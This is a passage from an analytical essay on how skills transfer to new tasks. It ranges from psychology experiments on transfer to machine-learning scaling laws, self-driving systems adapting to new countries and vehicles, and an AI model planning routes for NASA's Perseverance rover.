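Thorndike and Woodworth had people practice estimating the areas of rectangles until they were much more accurate, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. On different shapes of about the same size, people improved less than half as much as they had on the rectangles. In another experiment, people learned to judge the length of lines about an inch long, but were no better than before at judging lines of 6 to 12 inches.

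Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements. Someone who learns to estimate the areas of rectangles may pick up a habit that also works for triangles, such as correcting a tendency to guess too low, but does not become better at judging in general.

The problem with this theory is that "element" is vague. If transfer occurs, a supporter can nearly always find something the two tasks have in common, and if it doesn't, the supporter can say the common elements were unimportant. The theory is more useful when somebody lists the elements beforehand. The designers of the 1-g trainer in effect did this by copying the handle, the seats and even the dummy disconnects. They could not copy lunar gravity, and the crew found that the rover handled differently from the trainer in two respects, one of which was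 stopping distance.

### Noticing that old knowledge applies

People can also fail to transfer what they know because it doesn't occur to them to use it. In the best-known demonstration, *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a problem about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Only about one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

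Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and the mines will explode under a large force but not a small one. The general splits the army into small groups and sends them along different roads to arrive together. In one experiment, people memorized this story and two unrelated ones, thinking it was a memory test. Gick and Holyoak then gave them the tumor problem. About nine in ten solved it when given a hint that one of the stories might help, but only about one in five did without the hint.

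Nearly everyone could apply the story, then, but most people didn't notice that it was relevant, although they had read it only minutes before. In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that people who had compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to notice the connection without a hint. Comparing the stories seems to help people separate the general idea from details like the soldiers and the fortress. This may be one reason broad experience helps, since someone who has met an idea in many settings depends less on the details of any one setting.

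The astronauts hardly had to notice for themselves that their knowledge of driving applied to the rover. It had wheels and seats, its makers called it a vehicle, and instructors told the astronauts exactly which skills they would need. The analogy therefore omits noticing, the step at which Gick and Holyoak's participants most often failed. A harder test of a driver's generality would be whether a lesson from the road, such as leaving more room when stopping takes longer, occurred to them while planning a project at work.

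### Six kinds of distance

By the end of the 20th century, psychologists had run many transfer experiments but agreed little about what the results showed. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002) that this was partly because researchers meant different things by "far" transfer. Some called transfer far when the subject matter changed, and others when people used what they had learned months later or outside the laboratory.

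Barnett and Ceci separate six ways in which the setting can change. We can apply them to the rover, comparing someone who has driven only a car with someone who has also used the trainers:

| Dimension | From a car alone | From the trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Fairly near: both are driving | Very near: almost the same vehicle |
| Physical setting | Very far: from roads to the Moon | Far, although the training grounds had craters |
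| Time since learning | Near for someone who still drives | Near: weeks or months |
| Purpose | Moderate: from everyday travel to exploration | Near: rehearsals of the same work |
| Social setting | Moderate: a partner and Houston take part | Near: the same partner |
| Form of the task | Near: practical in both cases | Near: practical in both cases |

The entries are rough judgments, but they put driving on the Moon fairly close to driving on Earth in knowledge domain, which matters most for definitions of AGI, even for someone who has driven only a car. The analogy is probably so striking because the Moon is about as far as anyone has ever gone from where they learned to drive, and people easily mistake this for distance in every other respect.

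Barnett and Ceci also classify transfer by what people transfer, which may be a fixed procedure or a general principle, and by what they have to remember. Scott was told to drive and had only to do it. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment without the hint, people had to recall the story, recognize that it was relevant and apply it. The rover tested a very easy kind of transfer by this standard, even though driving it demanded all of Scott's attention.

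### Whether training one skill raises others

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have used a series of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, to assess whether chess lessons, music lessons and memory training improve other abilities.

They express the results as *effect sizes*. In its simplest form, an effect size is

(mean of trained group − mean of control group) / standard deviation,

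where the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.34 would be about 5 points, and an effect of 0.12 about 2 points.

The choice of control group makes a large difference to the results. Children who get chess lessons also get a new activity, an enthusiastic teacher and the impression that they are expected to improve. If the control group carries on as usual, any of these could explain the result. An *active control* group does something equally new and engaging, such as learning checkers, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from chess itself.

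In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), Sala and Gobet found an average effect size of about 0.34, but hardly any of the studies had an active control group, which makes the result less impressive. When they later compared chess lessons with lessons in checkers and Go, they found no clear advantage for chess in solving mathematical problems.

Music lessons followed the same pattern. *Cognitive and Academic Benefits of Music Training with Children* (2020) found an average effect of about 0.18, but the effect was around zero in studies that assigned children at random and had active controls. Memory training is a particularly good test because working memory contributes to many other abilities. *Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children* (2017) found an effect of about 0.46 on other memory tasks but only 0.12 on more distant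 abilities such as reasoning and mathematics. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined many meta-analyses and concluded that the average far-transfer effect was zero once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann (2022), however, reanalyzed the music studies and argued that small benefits remain. A particular program could also work even if the average effect is near zero. But if far transfer were easy to produce, decades of attempts should have given a clearer result.

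School is the best candidate for an exception. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points. This is hard to reconcile with a strict view that training never spreads. However, a year of school includes far more practice in many more subjects than a course of chess lessons, and some of it resembles the test questions. The gains may be many near transfers added together.

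### Learning a new task is a different test

The chess and music studies suggest that people carry little from one domain to another, but they don't refute the rover analogy because they measure something different. A typical study trains people in one skill and then measures whether they have improved at another that they did not practice. In the analogy, the driver does practice the new task, and the question is how quickly they learn it given everything they already know.

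The answers can differ greatly. Twenty driving lessons might barely raise someone's score on a test of piloting a boat. The same person might still learn to pilot the boat in a weekend, because they can already read a chart, follow instructions, judge distances and stay calm when something goes wrong. A study of the driving lessons would not measure the effect of these abilities, because the control group would have them too.

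To measure the effect of one course, the transfer studies deliberately factor out a lifetime of learning, which the analogy depends on. (How to compare that learning with a machine's training is a separate problem.) Sala and Gobet's results are therefore good evidence that practicing a single skill by itself does not make people more intelligent in general, but weak evidence about how fast an experienced adult can learn something new.

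Experiments that measure learning time show more transfer. In *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989), Mark Singley and John Anderson studied people learning to use computer text editors. People who had learned one editor that worked line by line learned a second one much faster than beginners did, even though the commands were different. They saved less time when they moved to an editor that displayed a whole screen of text. Singley and Anderson broke each skill down into small rules of the form "if this is the goal, do that", and the number of rules that two editors shared predicted the time saved reasonably well. Counting shared rules makes Thorndike and Woodworth's theory more precise. The experiment also resembles the rover case, in which a person learns a new machine after mastering a similar one.

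It is less clear how far this extends. An adult who can drive and takes up contract law will probably learn it much faster than someone who has never been to school, but driving will have contributed almost nothing. The driver will rely on reading, years of arguing about what is fair, and experience of following written rules. People seem able to learn very different domains because they have accumulated many smaller skills and ideas, some of which will be useful almost anywhere. They may also have a general ability to learn that doesn't depend on these, but studies of transfer alone can't separate the two, since any adult with such an ability also has the accumulated skills.

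The evidence therefore supports the claim that an adult with a lifetime of experience can usually become competent at an unfamiliar task with modest practice, especially if the task shares elements with things they have done before and someone tells them which of those things are relevant. The stronger claim, that learning one domain makes a person generally better at others, has little support. Anyone who uses the rover to explain general intelligence should credit the driver's success to everything the driver has learned, of which driving a car is only the most obvious part.

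## How to count what a learner already knows

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies spend years training self-driving systems. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, and that Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised software. Such comparisons count the teenager's training only from the first lesson, though people often cite them to show how badly machines learn. The rover story likewise counts only the driver's "little extra training".

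Some people infer from the gap that present AI lacks an important way of learning. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that AGI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. The LessWrong post argues instead that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. By the first lesson, the teenager has spent nearly two decades learning to judge speed, guess what a cyclist will do next and follow instructions, so in machine-learning terms the lessons are fine-tuning after a very long pretraining.

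### Three ways to count

Suppose the teenager takes 30 hours of lessons at age 17. If they have been awake for 16 hours a day, they have had about 99,000 waking hours by then (17 × 365 × 16 = 99,280), so the lessons make up about 0.03% of their experience. We could also count evolution, which gave them eyes, a sense of balance and a brain that learns.

To compare these totals with a machine's, we also need the machine's experience in hours. If Waymo's cars averaged 30 miles per hour, which is only a guess, their 200 million miles took about 6.7 million hours. For evolution, we could count the waking hours of a single line of ancestors over 500 million years, again at 16 hours a day.

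| What we count for the teenager | Hours | Waymo's hours for each of the teenager's |
|---|---|---|
| Driving lessons | 30 | About 220,000 |
| Waking life before the lessons | 99,280 | About 67 |
| Waking life of one line of ancestors | 2.9 trillion | About 0.000002 |

The last row deserves little weight because there is no agreed unit for what evolution contributes. Depending on the unit, evolution gave the teenager either vastly more than any machine has had or almost nothing. Our ancestors passed on only their genes, not what they had learned. The human genome has roughly 3 billion base pairs, each storing at most two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the raw text in a large training set, which the post puts at about 80 terabytes.

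The unit also matters for what people learn after birth, because a child has had far less training than a large language model if we count words, but more if we count bits. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train the largest language models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), at least 100,000 times as many. But *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12, roughly 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text.

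One commenter on the post objected that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else, so the quantity of sensory data is probably not what makes people good learners. This objection is strong for subjects like algebra or law but weaker for driving, which depends on sight.

Waymo's figure is no more certain. The cars drove those 200 million miles by themselves, so they could already drive, and the figure doesn't show how much practice they needed to learn. But Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles, and each billion would add about 33 million hours at the same speed. Engineers have also spent more than a century adapting cars, signs and roads to human drivers, which gives the teenager an advantage that no total includes.

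Which total to use depends on what we want to know. A company that already has a pretrained model cares mostly about how much new data the next task will require. In the rover story we count the same thing for a person, so the comparable figure for a machine is how much more training a finished driving system needs in an unfamiliar vehicle or a new country. Someone comparing two methods of learning should instead count all the relevant experience each learner has had, as Chollet's formula is meant to do. Evolution matters most to someone who wants to know how hard it would be to design such a learner from scratch.

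### Giving a machine the same upbringing

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* presented Steven Byrnes as inferring from the gap that much better learning algorithms remain to be found. Byrnes replied in the comments that this misread him. He agreed that comparing 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair, because the teenager also has life experience. But he argued that no known algorithm could pass the driving test described earlier, in which 18 years of varied experience are followed by 30 hours of practice. Pointing out that teenagers are pretrained does not answer this argument, because the test already includes the pretraining.

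The post's author conceded that the wording could mislead, and agreed that AGI doesn't exist yet and that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. They disagree about how far existing methods could go. The author's example was EfficientZero V2, a program that learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, although it would need over 1,000 times the memory of a Tesla's current computer.

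Two years around the clock is 17,520 hours, almost 600 times as long as the teenager's lessons but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life. So even if the author is right, people could still argue about whether the machine had learned quickly. Nobody has tried it, and the 60% is a guess. Byrnes has the stronger case about existing algorithms, because he only has to claim that nobody has shown one doing this. It is harder to infer how different the missing ideas would have to be.

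According to the post, much of the gap in driving comes from size. A human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, while the 16 gigabytes of memory in a Tesla can hold roughly 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. If a synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is nearly 5,000 times larger. Larger models generally need less data to reach the same performance, so a small model in a car may need many more miles of driving to make up for its size.

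A comment in *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized*, another LessWrong discussion, points out a limit to this explanation. According to a well-known formula for language models, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold, whereas the gap to explain is between a thousandfold and a millionfold. How serious this limit is depends again on how we count. A tenfold saving would hardly matter against a ratio of 220,000, but it would reduce a ratio of 67 to about 7.

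### What evolution can't have taught us

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks people have a better method of learning than AI models do, though driving isn't his main evidence. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He accepts that evolution may explain much of our skill at seeing and moving, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He remembers that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, even though a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety.

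Like Yudkowsky, Sutskever relies on skills too recent to have evolved, in his case mathematics and programming. He infers that if people still learn these skills reliably and from little data, the reason is probably some general principle of learning and not a complicated prior. The teenage driver is a poor example for his side of the dispute, because driving relies heavily on sight and movement, which did evolve.

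The argument works against evolved knowledge of programming, but it doesn't exclude help from the 99,000 hours in which a student has learned to read, count and follow a procedure. Sutskever, describing the models of late 2025, also says that a 15-year-old has had only a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data and knows much less, yet understands what they know more deeply. The fraction is tiny only if we count words and leave out what the 15-year-old has seen.

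Another of Sutskever's examples avoids some of these problems. One student practices for programming contests for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and says that AI models resemble the first. Two students of the same age have been awake for about the same time and have much the same evolutionary history, so neither factor explains why one needs a hundredth of the practice, though the content of their earlier experience might. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered only that they had the "it" factor.

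Sutskever also told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI", meaning that any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by continuing to learn. He thinks the term AGI has led people to imagine a finished system that can already do every job, partly because pretraining improves a model at nearly everything at once. He would rather build something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who can learn any job. His remark is an objection to defining AGI by what a system already knows. Yudkowsky and Byrnes instead define it by the ability to learn, so the 15-year-old is much closer to what they mean by AGI than the finished system is.

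### A video game without familiar cues

An experimenter can make some of people's prior knowledge useless and see how much they slow down, instead of estimating how much they know beforehand. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a hostile creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They didn't tell players the goal. Most of the altered versions changed only how things looked, and the shortest route to the door was the same in every version. A different group of 120 people played each version.

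| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognizable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
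| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No visual cues about objects at all | 20 | 40 |

In the 7.6-minute version, as in the 4.7-minute one, Dubey and colleagues kept the normal pictures of objects and disguised the empty space. They also gave every platform and ladder a different look, so players who had found one ladder couldn't recognize the next.

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the people who quit were the slowest, the 20-minute average understates the difficulty.

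People who could use what they know about objects took 1.8 minutes and people who couldn't took 20, so the formula gives a saving in practice from earlier experience of (20 − 1.8) / 20, or 91%. A complete novice would presumably take longer than 20 minutes, because these players still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Turning the original game on its side, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the average time from 1.8 to about 3 minutes.

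Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish it, or 6,500 when the researchers removed the familiar pictures. The program needed about 4 million either way, because it started with no information about what a ladder is for. It took nearly twice as long when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because the program used a type of network built on the assumption that visual similarity matters, which means it had a prior too.

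Both sides of the driving dispute can use these results. Knowledge of objects, which most players wouldn't have thought of as knowledge, made people 11 times as fast at the larger game. But in the smaller game, the program still needed about 600 times as many key presses as people without the familiar pictures. The rest of the difference may come from knowledge the researchers left intact, such as the expectation that a game has a goal, or from people's better way of learning. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the program was an early one with no pretraining.

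Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, the researchers hid rewards in empty space and drew a princess on the screen. The 30 human players went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Measuring transfer in units of data

Every adult brings some experience to a driving lesson, so we can't find out how long a true novice would take. With a machine, researchers can create the novice by training an identical model from scratch. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, using language models that learned to predict Python code. Some models started from scratch, while others had first trained on ordinary English text.

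They then worked out how much additional Python a model from scratch would need to predict code as well as a pretrained model of the same size. They called this amount the *effective data transferred*. If *T* is that amount, *F* the amount of Python used for fine-tuning (both in characters) and *N* the number of parameters, their formula is

*T* = *k* × *F*^α × *N*^β.

For transfer from English to Python, they estimated *k* = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. Then *F*^α is about 9.68 and *N*^β about 774, so

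*T* ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million.

Pretraining on English helped the model as much as 142 million characters of Python would have, about 475 times as much as it saw in fine-tuning. (Hernandez and colleagues label the same example as roughly 1,000 times on their graph, so the formula is off by about a factor of two.) With ten times as much Python, *T* rises only to about 215 million characters, or 72 times the fine-tuning data, so pretraining helps proportionally more when fine-tuning data is scarce.

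When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, *k* rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. For the same example, *T* is about 546 million, nearly four times its value with English alone. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller α as a sign that two domains are closer.

The formula measures how much data from the new domain pretraining replaces, not how much data pretraining used. The English text came to 24 billion characters, or about 170 for every character of Python it replaced. That would be inefficient for someone who wanted only a Python model and had plenty of Python, but the same pretraining can help with many other tasks. Similarly, hardly any of the teenager's 99,000 hours were preparation for driving in particular.

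Pretraining could also hurt performance. When small models had a lot of Python to train on, those pretrained on English ended up worse than those trained from scratch, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call "ossification". Their formula covers only cases where fine-tuning data is scarce, and they tested transfer only to Python.

These results are old and come from models that are small by today's standards, but researchers still use the idea. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the formula to choose how much fine-tuning data to take from each domain. Other papers measure transfer between more pairs of domains. *ATLAS* (2025) covers 38 languages and finds that they can interfere with each other as well as help. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) studies models that interpret recordings of the heart's electrical activity.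 It finds that pretraining reduced the data needed for all six tasks tested, but that transfer was limited on one task less similar to the pretraining data.

It is tempting to treat such measurements as a map of how far apart domains are. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, gives a reason for caution. He fine-tuned one language model on five datasets and fitted the formula

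error = (*A* × *p*^(−α) + *G*) × *f*^(−β) + *E*,

where *p* is the amount of pretraining, *f* the amount of fine-tuning data and *E* the error that no amount of training can remove. The "transfer gap" *G* represents what would be left for fine-tuning to do even after unlimited pretraining. It was 0.17 for mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented universe. But it was only 0.55 for the genome of a house cat, less than the 1.31 for a statistics textbook, although the model had trained mainly on text. Barnett's explanation is that the genome is so unpredictable that there is little in it to learn. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model's knowledge transfers well or that the new domain has little to teach.

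Pretraining also reduces the practice needed for physical tasks, though the reported reductions are much smaller than in the Python example. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, describes tests at the Toyota Research Institute in which pretrained models needed 3 to 5 times less data for a task than models trained on that task alone. The advantage grew when conditions differed from those in training, but without fine-tuning the pretrained models gave mixed results. *RoboCasa365* (2026) found a roughly threefold reduction in the data needed for simulated robots. However, 34 of its 50 target tasks also appeared in the pretraining data, so much of the later training was further practice at familiar tasks.

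## Whether AI systems transfer to new roads, vehicles and planets

Most British drivers who rent a car in the United States learn without lessons to keep to the right, handle four-way stops and turn right on a red light where that is allowed. In late 2024 a self-driving system that the British company Wayve had trained on British roads began driving in the United States, where it faced the same differences.

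Wayve's software is a single large model that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. Its engineers don't write rules for particular streets or give it detailed maps, so whatever it does well on a foreign road must come from its earlier training or from new data.

### From Britain to America

Wayve published its first results in March 2025. According to the company's announcement in Automotive World, *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, 500 hours of American driving data collected over eight weeks brought the system close to its British level in cities and on highways. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the system performed worse in the US than in Britain without any American data. The first 100 hours of data improved its performance fivefold, and another 400 hours led to a fortyfold improvement.

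Neither account specifies which quantity improved. Suppose it was the distance between safety-driver takeovers, and that the system began at 2 miles. It would have reached 10 miles after 100 hours. After 500 hours, it would have reached 80 miles if the fortyfold gain is measured from the start, or 400 miles if it is measured from the 100-hour mark. Either distance would be too short for anyone to want to ride without a safety driver. So we can tell from the ratios that the system improved a great deal, but not how well it drove.

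We also can't calculate how much practice the British training saved. In the formula for savings, *n*₁ is about 500 hours, but Wayve doesn't report *n*₀, the amount of American data that an untrained model would have needed to perform as well. The British training saved 99% of the practice if *n*₀ was 50,000 hours, but only half if it was 1,000. NASA didn't have this figure for the Apollo crews either, but Wayve could get it by training a second model from scratch on American data.

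Wayve comes closest to such a comparison when it reports that training on British, American and German data together improved performance in each region more than training on local data alone. This is positive transfer in the ordinary sense, and it makes it unlikely that the system simply learned each country separately. The announcement doesn't give the size of the benefit.

Without any German training data, the system then did three times as well in its first German tests as it had in its first American ones. Wayve credits the variety of its training data. But Germans drive on the right, as Americans do, so the system had already learned one of the largest differences from driving in Britain. German roads may also have been easier for it in other ways. To separate these explanations, Wayve would have to run the same German tests on a model trained only on British data.

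Even by the company's own figures, the system adapted more slowly than people do. Its 500 hours are about 17 times the teenager's 30 hours of lessons, although it already knew how to drive. But eight weeks of data collection is a small burden for a company that wants to sell the same software to carmakers on both continents.

### From one vehicle to another

Moving to a new vehicle resembles the rover story more than moving to a new country does. Automotive World reports that after Wayve trained its system on 100 hours of data from a new type of vehicle, the system's performance in that vehicle improved eightfold.

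A large gain can reflect a bad start, so an eightfold gain in a new vehicle, compared with a fivefold gain in America from the same amount of data, doesn't show that a new vehicle is easier to learn than a new country. If the system began at half a mile between takeovers in the new vehicle, an eightfold gain would bring it to 4 miles, still worse than the 10 miles it reached in America in the example above.

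Waabi, a Canadian company that automates trucks, says that a system trained to drive a Peterbilt truck drove a Volvo truck on highways and city streets without human intervention from the first mile. The company says this took no new data, although the trucks differed in size, sensors and control systems. If this is right, the result is impressive, but it is near transfer, because both vehicles are heavy trucks that do the same work on the same kinds of road.

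Waymo is more cautious about its own software. In July 2026 it reported that it had begun driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board (Waymo, 2026). The company uses this phase to check the system before letting the vehicle drive with nobody inside to take over.

A new vehicle also poses different problems for software than for a person. The lunar rover's T-shaped handle was strange to anyone used to a steering wheel, but engineers can connect a program that outputs a steering angle and a speed to either control. The program has more trouble when its cameras sit at a different height, or when the vehicle takes longer to stop than those in its training data. The Apollo crew also had to relearn stopping distance on the Moon.

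### Five hundred cities without local fine-tuning

In February 2026 Wayve announced a much larger test (Wayve, 2026). It claims that within a year its system drove in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan "zero-shot", meaning without fine-tuning for any city beforehand. The company counts each city as a domain.

However, only 39% of the cities were entirely new to the model. Wayve had no local data for 219 of the 560, less than 10 kilometers of driving for 260 and less than 100 kilometers for the other 81. Among the first 90 cities on the tour, the share was 14%, according to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025).

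A model is unlikely to learn a city from 10 kilometers of driving, which is perhaps 20 minutes in city traffic, so those kilometers matter less than the choice of domain. Wayve trained the model on data from more than 70 countries, so a new city was often a new place in a familiar country. Someone who learned to drive in Lyon doesn't usually count driving in Bordeaux as a new domain. On Chollet's scale, much of the tour would be local generalization, although the Alpine hairpins and the tractor trails in rural Italy may have required more.

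The training data also explains how Wayve's system, which had needed 500 hours of data to drive well in America, could drive in hundreds of cities a year later with no adjustment. By then, its training included driving from America, Germany and Japan. Wayve had moved much of the learning from fine-tuning to pretraining, so counting only the new data used to adapt the system leaves that learning out.

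"Driving in" a city also sets no minimum level of performance. On the first part of the tour, the cars drove for over 10,000 hours with a person supervising. Wayve reports the hours, the cities and the kinds of weather, but not how often the supervisor took over. A system that needed help every 5 miles and one that needed it every 5,000 could both have completed the tour.

### What outsiders saw

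A few people from outside Wayve have described riding in its cars. J. Dickmann, an engineer with two decades of experience in automated driving, spent a morning in one near Stuttgart in December 2025. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025) describes a route with a motorway, rural roads and old town centers. At one narrow left turn between parked cars, a delivery van came the other way. The car slowed well in advance, kept to the right and made the turn without touching the curb or forcing the van to brake hard. Several times Dickmann got ready to intervene and found there was no need.

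Dickmann was skeptical before the ride and cautiously optimistic after it, but took only one ride, without heavy rain, snow or low sun, and made no measurements. The ride is also weak evidence of transfer, because Wayve has a test center in the area and its own cars collect training data around Stuttgart.

The same is true of London, where Wayve has tested its technology since 2018 (Ziady, 2026, *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London this summer*). A Reuters journalist took a test ride there in June 2026, and according to Geo News' *London's first robotaxis 'expected in months'* (2026), the car coped with buses pulling out, swerving cyclists and pedestrians stepping onto crossings. During a demonstration for the news agency AFP in September, a human operator briefly took back control at an intersection near Big Ben. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first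 robotaxi service* reports that the paid service began two days later, with a supervisor behind the wheel of every car.

After eight years in the city it knows best, Wayve's system still drives with a supervisor, partly because no company had yet begun London's approval process for taxis without one. But the supervisor's presence suggests that the 500 cities were a much easier test than driving alone would be. These rides are good evidence that the system can handle difficult streets. To check the claim about transfer, an outsider would need to choose a city Wayve had never visited and count the takeovers.

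### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo holds itself to the higher standard because it runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service was available in 14 cities after its September expansion.

Waymo follows much the same procedure in each new city. Its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the company compares the system's driving there with an established baseline and looks for local peculiarities. If any cause trouble, engineers refine the software, then test it on real roads and in simulation.

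In San Diego, Waymo went from its first test drive to its first public ride in no more than about eight months. It began test drives with a safety driver in early 2026, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026). In July it announced driverless rides for its employees, and on September 2 it began admitting members of the public who had signed up. On October 14, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in the city could now hail a ride.

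Before it opened in Denver, Waymo spent several months mapping roads, training the system, building local teams and talking to residents, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. Only part of that time went into teaching the software, and a taxi firm with human drivers would also need some months to find a garage and get to know the city council. Waymo had to prepare separately for Denver's snow, and first took its cars on winter training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, according to Quartz (2026).

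Comparing these months with Wayve's zero-shot drives doesn't show that Wayve's system transfers better, because the amount of preparation a system needs depends on the standard it has to reach. Waymo's system might also have managed a supervised tour of San Diego on its first day. The last improvements before engineers can remove the human supervisor probably take the most work.

Waymo also says it finds fewer local peculiarities in each new city. This would be the best evidence of transfer in Waymo's record, because it would mean each city helps prepare the system for the next. But the company doesn't give the number of peculiarities for any city, so we can't tell how fast that number is falling.

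Some of the worst failures of Waymo's driving system have happened in areas it already served. Waymo has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022. During the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, several of its cars sat in traffic until their batteries ran out and another drove toward the fireworks, Hindustan Times reports. Elsewhere, some Waymo cars have driven onto flooded roads. A familiar street on an unusual night may differ more from a driving system's training data than an ordinary street in a new city does. The number of new cities is therefore a poor measure of how far a system has generalized if those cities mostly contain ordinary streets.

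### Two drives on Mars

On December 8 and 10, 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 meters across Mars on routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the rover, calls them the first AI-planned drives on another world. At first sight, the drives match the lunar rover analogy, with an AI replacing the human driver and Mars replacing the Moon.

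Nobody can steer a Mars rover from Earth as it moves, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive. Human planners instead study images of the ground and mark a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. They send the whole list to the rover, which follows it and reports back. Claude took over marking the waypoints.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned the route. JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from their years of driving the rover. Claude then examined images taken from orbit and, according to JPL, also had data on the slope of the ground. It identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and joined ten-meter segments into a path around them. It then critiqued and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for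 an earlier Mars mission.

The engineers ran these commands through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side, and the human planners divided the route there into shorter segments than Claude had.

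JPL was less careful in describing the human contribution. It announced that the route was created "without the input of human route planners" and that the AI used the same images and data as those planners do. Anthropic's account contradicts both claims. I find Anthropic's account more believable because a company has little reason to invent corrections to its own product's work.

Claude's work was closer to planning David Scott's route on the Moon than to driving his rover. Scott had about a second to react to a crater, while Claude's plan went through a simulation and a human review before the rover moved. During the drive, the rover's own navigation system, AutoNav, steered around obstacles between the waypoints. On the second drive, the rover took two and a half hours to cover a distance that Scott would have covered in under two minutes at his average speed.

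The drives do show a different kind of transfer. Anthropic describes Claude as the same model that people use to draft emails and build software, so nobody had built it specially for Mars. It applied general skills in reading images and writing code to a planner's job, which required an obscure command language. The engineers had prepared material for it to work from, but a new human planner would also expect some instruction. We don't know how much of Claude's pretraining data was about Mars rovers, and NASA has published a lot about them.

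Two successful drives are also weak evidence of reliability. A planner whose routes fail a quarter of the time would still succeed twice in a row 56% of the time (0.75²), and experts had corrected both of these routes before the drives. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time they spend planning routes. That would be useful, but it depends on engineers checking the plans.

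### From an orchard to a simulated Moon

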